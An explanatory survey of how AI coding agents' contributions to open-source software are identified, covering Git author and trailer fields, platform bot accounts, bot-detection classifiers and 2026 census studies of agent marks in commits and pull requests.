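# Identifying AI agents and tracing their provenance in open-source software

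## How a contribution reaches a project and what identity it carries

An AI coding agent is software built on a large language model that carries out a programming task over many steps, such as reading a project's files, editing them, running the tests and trying again when they fail. Agents now contribute to a great deal of open-source software, whose code anyone may use, change and share. Some of their contributions come from accounts that bear an agent's name. The rest come from the ordinary accounts of the people who run the agents, and can look exactly like work those people did by hand. Identifying agents means finding out which contributions they made. Tracing provenance also means finding out which tool produced a contribution and which person or company started the tool.

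People want this information for different reasons. Volunteers who review incoming changes have limited hours, and an agent can produce a large change faster than anyone can read it. Anyone who adds code to a licensed project on GitHub, the website that hosts much open-source work, agrees under GitHub's terms of service that they have the right to license it, which is harder to vouch for when a model wrote the code. Generated code may also contain subtle vulnerabilities, and Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, treat identifying it as a precondition for auditing the software supply chain, the outside code that a program is built from. When a change breaks something, the project needs a person who can explain the change and fix the problem. Researchers need accurate data. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, warns that a dataset that infers authorship from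 the submitting account will label agents' work as human, and studies that use the dataset will inherit the error.

### Commits, pull requests and merges

A project keeps its files in a repository, a folder with the history of every change to it. Most projects use a program called Git to keep that history. GitHub and GitLab host Git repositories and add user accounts, discussion and code review.

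Git records a project's history as commits. Each commit is a recorded change to one or more files, with a short message that describes it. Git computes a 40-character ID, called a hash, from the commit's contents, so any alteration produces a different commit with a different hash.

Contributors usually prepare their commits on a branch, a parallel version of the files that leaves the main version unchanged. They then open a pull request, a request for the project to accept the commits, which has its own title, description and discussion thread. A maintainer, someone who manages the repository, reads the change, may ask for corrections, and merges it into the main branch if satisfied. People with write permission can also push commits straight to the main branch, so some commits have no pull request.

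### Where a name can appear

Git records an author and a committer with every commit. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that somebody else sent in. Both fields are free text, and Git doesn't verify them. Git fills them from settings on the user's computer, and its commit command has an option that replaces the author with any name and address. An agent on a developer's laptop will normally commit under the developer's name because that is the name in the settings.

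The commit message is also free text, but it may end in trailers, which are structured lines that software can read. The most common trailer here is Co-authored-by, which credits an additional author. Many agents use it to name themselves. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that some agents write Co-Authored-By instead, so a search has to ignore capitalization. The cloud version of Copilot, GitHub's agent, adds a trailer that links to the log of the session in which it made the change, as GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

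A commit can also carry a signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key approved its exact content. Signatures are optional unless a project requires them. Copilot's cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, and GitHub displays them as "Verified". Before that, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), projects that required signed commits could not use the agent.

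The platform, rather than Git, keeps the remaining records. GitHub attributes every action, such as opening a pull request or posting a review, to the account that took it. The pull request also shows its branch name, and some agents include their name in it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025) gives the example "copilot/add-theme-switcher". Anyone can give a branch such a name, just as anyone can type a trailer. Of all these records, only the commit signature and the platform account depend on someone holding a secret, such as a key or a login.

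### People, machine accounts and registered applications

An ordinary user account belongs to a person. GitHub's terms require a human to create it and forbid automated registration. They also permit machine accounts, which a human sets up solely for automated tasks. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible" for what it does. It is still technically a user account, and its profile can look the same as a person's.

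Software can instead register with the platform as an application, which GitHub calls a GitHub App. The app has its own identity and receives permission for specific repositories. When it acts under that identity, GitHub shows its account with a bot tag. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the account names used to recognise four agents. Two of them, "devin-ai-integration[bot]" and "google-labs-jules[bot]", include the tag, while "Copilot" and "cursoragent" do not. The tag does not show that an account uses a language model, since a simple program that updates dependencies on a schedule can also have one.

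A registered application can also act on behalf of a user who has authorised it. GitHub then attributes the action to the user and places a small badge with the application's icon over the user's picture. The same program may therefore appear as a bot or as a user with a badge, depending on the type of access token it used. An agent that uses the developer's own login needs no registered application, and its actions may carry no badge.

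### Four questions that sound like one

"Is this an agent?" can mean at least four things, and a record that answers one of them may be useless for the others.

The platform records which account submitted a change, because someone had to log in or present a token. It is much harder to establish what wrote the change, since the writing may have happened on a private computer. Ghaleb describes the same agents working both through dedicated accounts that make their authorship explicit and under the accounts of developers who run them locally. Even an accurate mark may not identify the exact model, since "Claude" in a trailer is the name of a family of models and Copilot is a product that can run models from several companies.

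Under GitHub's terms, users are responsible for all content and activity under their accounts, with no exception for machine-written content.

GitHub's interface now mixes authorship with responsibility. Since June 2026, a search for a user's pull requests has also returned those that Copilot opened at that user's direction, and a new dashboard gives the author as "username with Copilot". GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) states that the purpose is to gather everything a user is responsible for. This aim is sensible, but it puts information about responsibility in a field called "author". The review rules follow the same logic. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, the developer who asked Copilot for a pull request cannot approve it, so someone else has to review it before the merge.

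### From autocompletion to an agent acting alone

With autocompletion, the editor proposes the rest of a line or function as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores it. With an agent on their own machine, the developer describes a task, watches the agent edit files and run tests, corrects it where necessary and commits the result. A cloud agent works with less supervision, taking a written task, running in the background on a remote machine and requesting a review when it has finished.

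So much work mixes human and agent contributions that it is hard to draw a line somewhere along this range and call everything past it agent work. A developer can mention Copilot in a comment on a pull request that a person wrote and ask for changes. Copilot then opens a second pull request on top of the first, as GitHub's *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025) describes, and once the developer merges it, the branch contains the work of both. People also revise agents' code. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, in which 45.1% of the merged ones went through further changes, including bug fixes and edits to fit the project's conventions.

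Marks also do not reliably separate an agent's work from a person's work with AI suggestions. In April 2026 the developers of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed a default so that the editor would add a Copilot co-author trailer to commits. The security vendor Penligent, in *VS Code Copilot Co-Author*, reports that the setting covered inline completions as well as agents' edits. A commit with one accepted suggestion could therefore carry the same trailer as a commit written entirely by an agent. Khosravani and Mockus advise treating commits with an agent's mark in the message as "agent-touched" rather than as fully the agent's own, although in a sample of 146 they judged only seven to be human work with the agent as co-author.

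Contributors and maintainers sometimes disagree about how much of a change AI produced. The maintainer of open-tv, an open-source media player, closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits identified an agent. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but Horikawa and colleagues note that the available evidence does not show how the code was produced.

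How much AI involvement matters probably depends on the concern. A project worried about copyright may care about a single accepted AI suggestion, while a tired reviewer may not mind who typed the code and mostly want to know whether a person read it before submitting it.

### One bug fix by four routes

Suppose a calendar library crashes on 29 February. Tom maintains the library, and Ana has write access to its repository. The fix, a few lines of code and a new test, is the same in every case below.

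In the cloud route, Ana gives the task to Copilot's cloud agent, which opens a draft pull request from a branch whose name begins with "copilot/". Each commit is signed and has Copilot as its author. One trailer credits Ana as co-author, and another links to the session log.

In the marked local route, Ana runs Claude Code on her laptop and submits the result from her own account. Her name is in the author and committer fields. The agent is named only in text, with a trailer that reads "Co-Authored-By: Claude" and perhaps a line in the pull request's description. Ghaleb notes that such text was the only way to identify Claude Code's work for AIDev, a large public dataset of agents' pull requests.

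The unmarked local route is the same, except that Ana has switched the trailer off, which takes one setting. Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor, another coding agent, lets them disable its trailer. Every identity record is then the same as if Ana had typed the fix herself. The repository may still contain a file of instructions for the agent, such as CLAUDE.md. That file is evidence that someone prepared the project for Claude Code, but it is weak evidence about this particular fix.

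In the squashed route, Ana submits three commits with the trailer on, as in the marked local route. Tom adds a fourth commit by hand to tidy a line. He then uses a squash merge to combine all four into one new commit on the main branch.

| Record | Cloud | Marked local | Unmarked local | Squashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author field | Copilot | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Trailers | Ana as co-author; link to session log | Claude as co-author | None | Claude as co-author, if the merge message keeps it; Tom as co-author |
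| Commit signature | The agent's | Ana's, if she signs | Ana's, if she signs | Original signatures do not carry over |
| Account behind the pull request | Copilot, at Ana's request | Ana | Ana | Ana |

The first three columns describe the commits in the pull request, and an ordinary merge preserves them. After a squash, the agent's trace depends on the new commit's message. For a pull request with several commits, GitHub's *About pull request merges* gives the default message as the pull request's title followed by a list of all the commit messages, which would include Ana's trailers. But Tom can edit that text before he merges, and a project can set its default to the title alone. If the trailer survives, it also covers the line Tom wrote by hand.

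Since 2019, when GitHub squashes commits, it has credited everyone who authored the original commits as a co-author of the new one, according to GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019). This helps if an agent was the author of a commit, as on the cloud route, but not if it appeared only in a trailer or in the committer field. On GitLab, the default author of a squashed commit is whoever opened the merge request, and the committer is whoever started the squash, according to GitLab's *Squash and merge*.

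Khosravani and Mockus attribute the near absence of Cursor and OpenAI's Codex from commit histories to squash merges, even though both agents open many pull requests. Given GitHub's co-author rule, that explanation fits best where the agent was never the author of the commits. Ghaleb reports that AIDev identified Cursor by its name in the committer field, so the explanation is at least plausible for Cursor. The pull request stays on the platform after the merge, with its account and discussion, but someone who downloads only the Git history will not see it.

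## Classifying accounts as bots or humans

Software projects used bots long before coding agents existed. A bot in this older sense is an automated account that does a fixed, repetitive job, such as updating dependencies, reporting test results or asking newcomers to sign a licence agreement. Bots can heavily bias studies of how people collaborate on code, so from about 2020 researchers built a series of classifiers to find them and keep them out of the data. In *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots in GitHub*, Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2020) re-examined 188,000 pull requests they had analysed earlier and found that bots had written 20% of the comments and accepted or rejected 25% of the pull requests.

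Bots that run as registered applications are easy to find because their names contain "[bot]". Classifiers are used to find the others, which run from ordinary user accounts. GitHub offers no way to tell these accounts from people's, according to Chidambaram, Decan and Mens in *A Bot Identification Model and Tool Based on GitHub Activity Sequences*. Of the 1,035 active bots they collected, 793 ran from ordinary accounts.

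### Counting repeated comments

BoDeGHa, the tool from the 2020 study, looks for repetition in the comments that an account has left on either pull requests or issues (discussion threads for reporting problems) in one repository. It needs at least ten comments and uses at most 100.

The tool first measures the distance between every pair of comments:

$$D(a,b)=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{|W_a\cap W_b|}{|W_a\cup W_b|}+\frac{\mathrm{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}\right)$$

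W is the set of distinct words in a comment, so the first part of the formula compares vocabulary. lev(a,b) is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one comment into the other, and the formula divides it by the length of the longer comment. The distance ranges from 0 for identical comments to 1 for comments with nothing in common.

Suppose an account has posted 12 comments on Tom's calendar library. Eight read "Tests passed for build 41", with a different build number each time, and four read "Please sign the contributor agreement". The comments for builds 41 and 42 share four of their six distinct words, so their vocabulary distance is 0.33. They differ in one character out of 25, so their character distance is 0.04, and the average of the two distances is 0.19. A test report and a request to sign share no words, so their vocabulary distance is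 1. Their lengths differ by 12 characters out of 37, so their character distance is at least 0.32 and the average is at least 0.66. If the cut-off is 0.5, a clustering algorithm will sort the 12 comments into two groups.

Tom has also posted 12 comments. Three are "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and the other nine are all different, so his comments form ten groups.

BoDeGHa then passes four numbers to a classifier: the number of groups, the number of comments, the number of empty comments, and the Gini coefficient of the group sizes, which is 0 when all groups are equally large. Empty comments suggest a person, because people often leave a pull request's description blank. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers. One tree might classify any account with more than ten comments in fewer than four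 groups as a bot. That tree would flag the first account but not Tom's. Their Gini coefficients, 0.17 and 0.15, are too close to help much here.

To train and test BoDeGHa, at least two researchers read each account's comments without seeing its name. They labelled 527 accounts as bots and 4,473 as humans, and kept 2,000 of the 5,000 accounts for the test. BoDeGHa found 192 of the 211 bots in the test set, a recall of 0.91. It also flagged 13 humans, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, was 0.94. Most of the mistakes are expected from a method that looks for repetition. The tool missed bots that copied people's messages from another system, and it flagged people who wrote little except "thank you" or "LGTM".

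The precision figure also depends on how common bots are in the data. The researchers deliberately added 438 likely bot accounts, and bots made up 10.5% of the labelled set. If bots were only 1% of accounts and the tool's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 56%.

### Commits, names and activity

In *Evaluating a bot detection model on git commit messages*, Golzadeh, Decan and Mens (2021) applied the same four features to commit messages. The resulting tool, BoDeGiC, needs only a Git repository and at least ten commits per contributor. They trained and tested it on 6,922 contributors, about half of them bots, and it reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.75. It misclassified 226 of the 1,417 humans in the test set as bots, a far higher rate than BoDeGHa's.

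Some of those mistakes were probably errors in the labels, which came from an earlier dataset. The researchers rechecked 100 contributors, including 50 that the classifier had apparently got wrong. They disagreed with the existing label in 19 cases and agreed with the classifier in all 19, so 19 of the 50 apparent mistakes were not mistakes.

The labels came from Dey, Mousavi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code*, who built a tool called BIMAN. Its input is the commit history of one author, identified by name and email address, and it combines three tests:

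- The name test checks whether "bot" appears as a separate word in the name or email address.
- The message test groups commit messages that are more than 40% alike. Few groups for many messages suggest a template.
- The file test is a random forest with six features, such as the number of different file types an author has changed and the average number of files per commit.

A second random forest combines the three results to classify each account as a bot or a human. The researchers collected candidate bots with the name test, removed the doubtful ones by hand, and added 13,150 randomly chosen humans to the remaining 13,150 bots. They used this set for the message and file tests.

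The name test alone had a precision of nearly 99%, but it recognised only 25 of 67 identities linked to well-known bots. The full tool, BIMAN, recognised 58, although its final step was trained with the same 67 identities as its examples of bots. BIMAN's median ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random bot higher than a random human, was 0.90. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

BIMAN did much worse in a more realistic trial. Dey and colleagues ran it on 10,000 random authors without "bot" in their names, and it flagged 1,167 of them. They examined 100 of the flagged authors and judged that at least nine were probably bots, which puts the precision at about 9%. Bots are rare among such authors, and choosing names without "bot" had removed the best clue.

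*BotHunter* (Abdellatif, Wessel and colleagues, 2022) takes a GitHub username and classifies the account with a random forest. The model uses 19 features of the account's profile, activity and message similarity, such as the number of followers, the median number of actions per day and the usual time taken to respond to an event. On 5,107 accounts, 679 of them bots, it had 95.7% precision and 89.4% recall. The two most useful features were the profile name and the username. The string "bot" appeared in 71% of the bots' usernames and 1% of the humans', so BotHunter is partly a refined version of the name test. It wrongly flagged 17 people with "bot" in their profiles, including one called "brokenbot".

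The same study reran BoDeGHa on its own collection of accounts, and recall dropped from 0.91 to 0.059. Abdellatif and colleagues point to the requirement of ten comments in a single repository, which many accounts don't meet. In 610 cases, BoDeGHa also classified the same account as a bot in one repository and a human in another.

*BotHawk* (Bi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has a similar design and more data, with 19,779 labelled accounts. Its model uses 17 features, including how regularly an account is active and how many other accounts it interacts with. The model estimates the probability that an account is a bot and compares it with a threshold. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.89, and its AUC was 0.947.

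Collecting this much information about every account is slow, a problem RABBIT addresses. *RABBIT* (2024) describes the first version, which applied a model with six features to an account's recent public events on GitHub. Chidambaram and colleagues later gave it a new model, BIMBAS, trained on 1,035 bots and 1,115 humans. According to the tool's documentation, reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, RABBIT downloads the latest events, sorts them into 24 types of activity, computes features from the sequence, and returns "Bot" or "Human" with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If there are too few events, it returns "Unknown". The features build on the team's earlier finding that bots and people differ in how many kinds of activity they perform and how quickly they move between repositories. The team reports that RABBIT's precision and recall are comparable to those of the best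 earlier tools, and that it covers more kinds of activity and runs more efficiently.

### How far the methods agree

Each tool did well on data its own developers had assembled. In *On the Accuracy of Bot Detection Techniques*, Golzadeh, Decan and Chidambaram (2022) tested five methods on the same 540 accounts, the 20 most active committers in each of 27 large projects. They checked every account by hand and found 50 bots. A method that labelled every account human would be right about 91% of the time, so the results for bots matter more than overall accuracy.

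| Method | Bots found (of 50) | Humans wrongly flagged (of 490) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's account type | 18 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| BoDeGHa | 25 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Name ends in "bot" | 26 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| List of 527 known bots | 31 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| BoDeGiC | 34 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| All five combined | 45 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The simple rules flagged no humans but missed many bots. BoDeGHa flagged more humans than bots. The five methods rarely all agreed about an account, but only four bots went undetected by all five, which is why combining the methods works so much better. The combined method's figures may be somewhat optimistic, since the researchers trained and cross-validated it on these same 540 accounts. Even a few errors can greatly affect a project's statistics. One of the seven people the combined method mistook for bots had made 38.4%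 of the commits that the study counted in their project.

The comparison had no separate category for accounts that a person shares with a script. The BoDeGHa researchers found 78 such accounts, belonging to people who let tools post comments in their name. They could not classify these accounts as either bots or humans, so they left them out of the labelled data. When they ran the classifier on them, it classified 57 as human and 21 as bots. Abdellatif and colleagues found 14 shared accounts among BotHunter's mistakes. These were labelled as bots in the dataset, but they followed a median of 87.5 other accounts, which is typical of a person.

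A single label can't describe such an account correctly, so *Identifying bot activity in GitHub pull request and issue comments* (2021) proposed classifying each comment separately.

### The simple rules in 2026

Researchers still use the simple rules. In *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, a registered report (a study plan published before the study is carried out), Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) first pick out the accounts that the AIDev dataset links to coding agents. They count any other account as a bot if GitHub tags it as one, if its username contains "bot", or if it appears on a list of 385 known bots. They count the rest as human.

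These rules are easy to apply and reproduce, but the second and third are less reliable than they appear. In the BoDeGHa data, 394 of the 527 bots and 169 of the 4,473 humans had "bot" in their usernames. The username rule alone would therefore have a precision of 70% on that dataset.

Lists of bots go out of date, and they can be wrong from the start. When Chidambaram and colleagues re-examined another team's list of 4,654 bots, 86.1% of the accounts failed their test for recent activity. They checked the remaining 645 by hand and judged 139 to be people.

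Rooijendijk and colleagues add a manual check of 242 randomly chosen accounts. They calculated this sample size from the 654 bot accounts in their previous study, using a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error. The report gives no error rate for the check. The calculation suggests that the sample contains only accounts that the rules flagged as bots. If so, the check can reveal people wrongly flagged but not automated accounts that the rules missed.

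### What changes with agents

The older tools work because the older bots are repetitive. Khosravani and Mockus describe those bots as having predictable schedules, template messages and a narrow range of files. They describe agents as producing varied work that depends on the context, often under identities that look human.

Dey and colleagues found that the timing of commits did little to separate bots from people. Of 454 bots with more than 1,000 commits each, they found that 36% were busiest during normal working hours. Such bots typically respond to what people do, so they tend to be active at the same times.

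The loss of repetition matters more. Suppose an agent with its own account posts 12 comments on the calendar library, each explaining a different fix. The comments form 12 groups, which makes the agent look more human than Tom, whose comments form ten. Golzadeh and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that text from models such as GPT-3 could weaken their classifier.

Features based on activity may have a similar problem. BotHunter misclassified 12 bots as humans because the bots did several kinds of work, such as opening pull requests and pushing commits. A coding agent does both and may also answer reviewers.

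If an agent has its own account, researchers can identify it by looking up the account name in a list, provided someone keeps the list current. General bot rules catch "devin-ai-integration[bot]" but miss "cursoragent", an ordinary user account without "bot" in its name. A bot classifier also only labels accounts as bot or human, so at best it gives Devin the same label as a dependency updater.

Looking up accounts fails when an agent works under a developer's name. Khosravani and Mockus searched the commit histories of public repositories up to the autumn of 2025 for Claude Code. They found 28,154 commits with Anthropic's email address in the author field, which was only 3.3% of the 850,157 they found when they also searched the commit messages. The true share is probably lower, because the larger total leaves out commits with no mark of Claude Code.

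This also affects studies that compare agents with people. Under the 2026 plan's rules, comments that an agent posts from a developer's account count as human, which could make the two groups look more alike than they are.

When Ana runs an agent from her own account, the account becomes a shared one, like the 78 that the BoDeGHa researchers excluded. Those made up only 1.5% of the accounts they examined, and excluding them did little harm. With agents, the shared accounts are often the ones researchers most want to understand. In 2021, Golzadeh and colleagues suggested that it might be better to classify each piece of activity than each contributor. Some newer classifiers do this for agents by classifying each pull request separately.

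## Counting agents by the marks they leave

A classifier for individual pull requests or commits needs labelled examples of agent work. Researchers usually get the labels from marks, which are account names, trailers, branch names and configuration files that name an agent. Counting marks is also the simplest way to estimate how much agents contribute to open source overall. Khosravani and Mockus published a census of this kind in June 2026. They searched World of Code, a research archive that covers more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other hosts, using snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026.

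### Four kinds of trace

World of Code stores its data in large tables that link authors, commits, files and projects. Searching the tables is far quicker than downloading 180 million repositories, and it doesn't involve reading any code. Khosravani and Mockus look for four kinds of trace, each with its own search:

- An agent account commits under one fixed name and email address. The researchers look up the address in the archive's list of authors. By December 2024, OpenHands, an open-source agent, had 7,972 commits of this kind.
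- A message signature is text in the commit message that names the agent, such as a trailer. The researchers search all messages for set phrases and ignore capitalization. "Generated by Replit" turned up 385,668 commits from Replit, an app-building service that commits its generated code automatically with a standard message.
- A name tag is a suffix on the developer's own name in the author field. With Aider, an agent that runs in the terminal, "Ana" becomes "Ana (aider)". A scan of every author name found 355 developers with this tag and 25,215 commits.
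- A configuration file may be the only trace an agent leaves. The researchers search the archive's lists of files for names such as CLAUDE.md, and the path must end with that name, so "CLAUDE.md.old" would not count. In the December 2024 snapshot they found a Copilot file in 92,276 projects, although fewer than 0.5% of commits had a trace of Copilot.

Any one of these searches alone would miss some agents entirely. Only four projects in the December 2024 snapshot had an Aider configuration file, so searching only for files would have missed nearly all of Aider's users. Cursor had a file in 28,909 projects but no marked commits, so searching only commits would have missed it.

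World of Code normally merges the names and addresses that one developer has used, so that each developer is counted once. Merging would turn "Ana (aider)" into "Ana" and remove the name tag, so the researchers search the original names. They also remove copied repositories before counting, because every copy of a project contains the same commits.

### How often the matches were right

To measure precision, Khosravani and Mockus took random samples of matches for each agent, type of trace and snapshot. They read the full message of each commit and labelled the match as right, wrong or uncertain. For configuration files, they checked whether the file belonged to the agent. They aimed for 30 matches for agents whose marks seemed most likely to change, including Claude Code and Replit, and eight for the others. They made 495 labels in total. The table gives the precision, with 95% confidence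 intervals in brackets.

| Trace | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent account | 100% (96.0–100) | 100% (96.0–100) |
| Message signature | 75.0% (64.5–83.2) | 90.5% (83.0–94.9) |
| Name tag | 78.9% (63.7–88.9) | 86.8% (72.7–94.2) |
| Configuration file | Not measured | 92.0% (81.2–96.8) |

Some mistakes arose because one rule matched authors named "Claude", which is also the name of some human developers. All eight of its matches in the October sample were wrong, as were four of the eight in April.

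The checks also exposed bad search phrases. For the October snapshot, "Generated by Replit" matched only four commits, three of them wrongly. Replit's standard messages also contain a trailer that begins "Replit-Commit-Author", and when the researchers added it to the search, the count rose to 312,705. The search for "codex" was too broad and picked up commits that only mentioned a repository or data field with that word in its name. The researchers narrowed it to "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli", which left 843 commits.

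None of this measures recall. An unmarked agent commit looks like any other commit, so the researchers had no complete list of agent work to compare their results with.

### What the census found

Claude Code's total depends heavily on the search method. In the October 2025 snapshot, account lookup found only 3.3% of its 850,157 marked commits, and by that count alone it would be the fifth most active agent. Including message search makes it second, behind Copilot's agent with 1,127,201. In the April 2026 snapshot, account lookup similarly found only 4.0% of 886,122 commits.

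The combined total leaves out unmarked commits, so it is a lower bound as long as false matches are rare. The October precision of 75% for message signatures covers several agents together. If it applied to Claude Code, roughly 200,000 of the counted commits would be mistakes. The true error rate is probably much lower, because the search matches only the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" or a trailer with Anthropic's email address, and people seldom type either by accident.

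In the census's April 2026 snapshot, 315,426 projects had at least one commit with an agent's mark. Within those projects, marked commits rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The share across all open-source projects must be lower, because the calculation leaves out every project without a marked commit. Some of the rise probably comes from projects that started using agents during those months, since a project whose first marked commit dates from March is still included in the December figure.

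Configuration files are weaker evidence of agent use. By April 2026, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had a commit with Claude's account or message signature. The other 36.4% may have used Claude Code with its marks turned off, or not used it at all.

### Why pull requests and commits show different agents

Li, Zhang and Hassan built AIDev, the main dataset for research on agents' pull requests. It contains 932,791 pull requests opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. They recognised five agents by their accounts, their branch names and text that names them. Khosravani and Mockus compared these pull requests with the marked commits in their October 2025 snapshot.

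| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Marked commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for almost nine in ten of AIDev's pull requests but is nearly absent from the commits. Claude Code has the fewest pull requests of the five agents but the second most commits.

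The gaps are too large to be explained by the datasets' different periods or by the fact that one pull request can contain many commits. For a fairer comparison, Khosravani and Mockus counted the repositories in which each method found Claude Code during AIDev's period. The commit search found 7,102 repositories, and AIDev had 1,915. AIDev missed 79% of those found by the commit search. For Codex, the commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories in AIDev.

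Working habits explain part of this. Suppose Ana asks the cloud version of Codex to fix the calendar library. Codex prepares a branch with its usual prefix, and a pull request follows. Tom squash-merges it, keeping only the title as the commit message. AIDev can count the pull request because the branch name identifies Codex, but the new commit on the main branch has no mark. The next day, Ana runs Claude Code on her laptop and pushes ten commits directly to main, each with a trailer. The census counts all ten, but AIDev counts none of them because Ana never opened a pull request.

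Khosravani and Mockus likewise attribute the missing Codex and Cursor commits to squash merges, and describe Claude Code and Devin as agents that commit directly. But they did not measure how many marks squash merges had removed, and Codex may have marked few of its commits to begin with. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites Codex as an agent that marks its pull requests but not its commits.

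The census's search rules may also contribute, because they recognise Codex by just two phrases. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* that users of Codex's command-line version can have it add a Co-authored-by trailer, and the trailer in Vaughan's example contains neither phrase. The count of zero for Cursor needs similar caution. Horikawa and colleagues found 1,160 commits from Cursor's agent account in 27 repositories, although they searched up to August 2026.

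Robbes and colleagues try to recover what squash merges hide. If a pull request's branch name or label identifies an agent, they treat all the submitter's commits in it as AI-assisted, then find the matching commits on the main branch. This method picks up Codex's work, but it also counts a squashed commit as AI-assisted even if a person wrote most of it.

A squash merge can also leave a clue in the commit message. Some of Copilot's messages contain the line "Initial plan", left over from its pull request workflow. Horikawa and colleagues found the line in 26.3% of Copilot's messages in February 2026 and 8.8% in April, before the share recovered. The bulleted lists that squash merges produce also became less common and then recovered. A search for "Initial plan" would have found about a third as large a share of Copilot's commits in April as in February. Horikawa and colleagues recommend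 that agent makers record authorship in a form that survives squash merging, such as signed commit metadata.

Whether researchers count pull requests or commits also affects what kind of work agents seem to do. Khosravani and Mockus applied the same rules to the titles of Devin's pull requests and to its commit messages. New features made up 45% of the pull requests they could classify but 21% of the commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. They conclude that the observed mix of work depends mostly on how people deploy an agent. Some of the difference may arise simply because a pull request that adds one feature can contain several commits that fix mistakes in it.

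Researchers can narrow the gap by searching the commits inside each pull request. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, did this for 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. They set aside pull requests that came from an agent's account or named an agent in their own text, then checked every commit in the rest against 14 rules adapted from the census. After they also removed ordinary bots, 12.3% of the pull requests that had looked human contained an agent's mark, and the share grew between January 2025 and May 2026. Ghaleb likewise found agents' marks in some pull requests that AIDev labels as human.

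### How many projects use agents

A few very active projects can produce a large share of all marked commits, so commit totals do not show how widely people have adopted agents. Robbes and colleagues instead estimated the share of projects that had adopted agents. In February 2026 they analysed 128,018 GitHub projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months, leaving out copies of other projects. Most GitHub repositories have fewer than ten stars, so the result describes fairly established projects.

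The researchers wrote 196 rules to detect 63 agents by their files, commit authors and co-authors, branch names and pull request labels. Two of the researchers checked about 400 each of the flagged files, commits and pull requests. They found no clear errors among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests. Another 15 files and 19 commits were borderline.

The researchers kept errors low partly by dropping doubtful rules. Aider's website recommends putting instructions for the agent in a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects use that name for guidelines meant for people, so the researchers ignored it. They accepted AGENTS.md as a sign of some agent but not of a particular one, because dozens of agents now use it. Khosravani and Mockus count that file under Codex, so their figures for Codex's configuration files probably include users of other agents.

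Robbes and colleagues reached their lower estimate by adding up visible traces. They found agents' files in 12,861 projects. Another 2,606 had no such file but named one in .gitignore, a list of files that Git should keep out of the repository. That makes 15,467 projects with some trace of an agent's files. Of the other 112,551 projects, 12,951 had AI-assisted commits. The total is 28,418 projects, or 22.20% of the 128,018 examined.

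The higher estimate allows for projects that show neither kind of trace. Only 61.03% of the projects with file traces also had commits that the researchers could recognise as AI-assisted. If the same is true of projects without file traces, the 12,951 they found are 61.03% of the real number:

$$\frac{12{,}951}{0.6103}\approx 21{,}220,\qquad \frac{15{,}467+21{,}220}{128{,}018}\approx 28.66\%$$

The assumption is hard to test. Developers who keep an agent's files out of the repository may also be more likely to turn off its trailer, in which case even 28.66% would be too low. Robbes and colleagues call the higher figure very rough. Their updated range for the end of May 2026 is 31.63% to 38.23%.

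Adoption can also mean very little in this count, since a project needs only one agent file or one marked commit to qualify. Of the projects with a visible agent file, 34.6% had no recognisable AI-assisted commits, and in another 7.4% such commits made up less than 1% of the total since adoption. By contrast, 18.8% had AI assistance in more than a fifth of their commits.

Younger projects were much more likely to have file traces. The rate was 26.37% in the youngest tenth of projects and 7.96% in the oldest. It was also high among large projects, at 25.15% in the tenth with the most pull requests, although agents may have opened some of those pull requests themselves.

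### Marks depend on settings

All these counts depend on what each agent adds by default and on how many people change it. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, Claude Code ends its commits with a Co-Authored-By trailer containing Anthropic's no-reply address and the name of the model in use, such as Claude Sonnet 5. It also adds "Generated with Claude Code" to pull request descriptions. Users can change or disable these texts in the settings. They can also put their own attribution instructions in a file such as CLAUDE.md, which take priority unless the user's organisation has fixed the text centrally.

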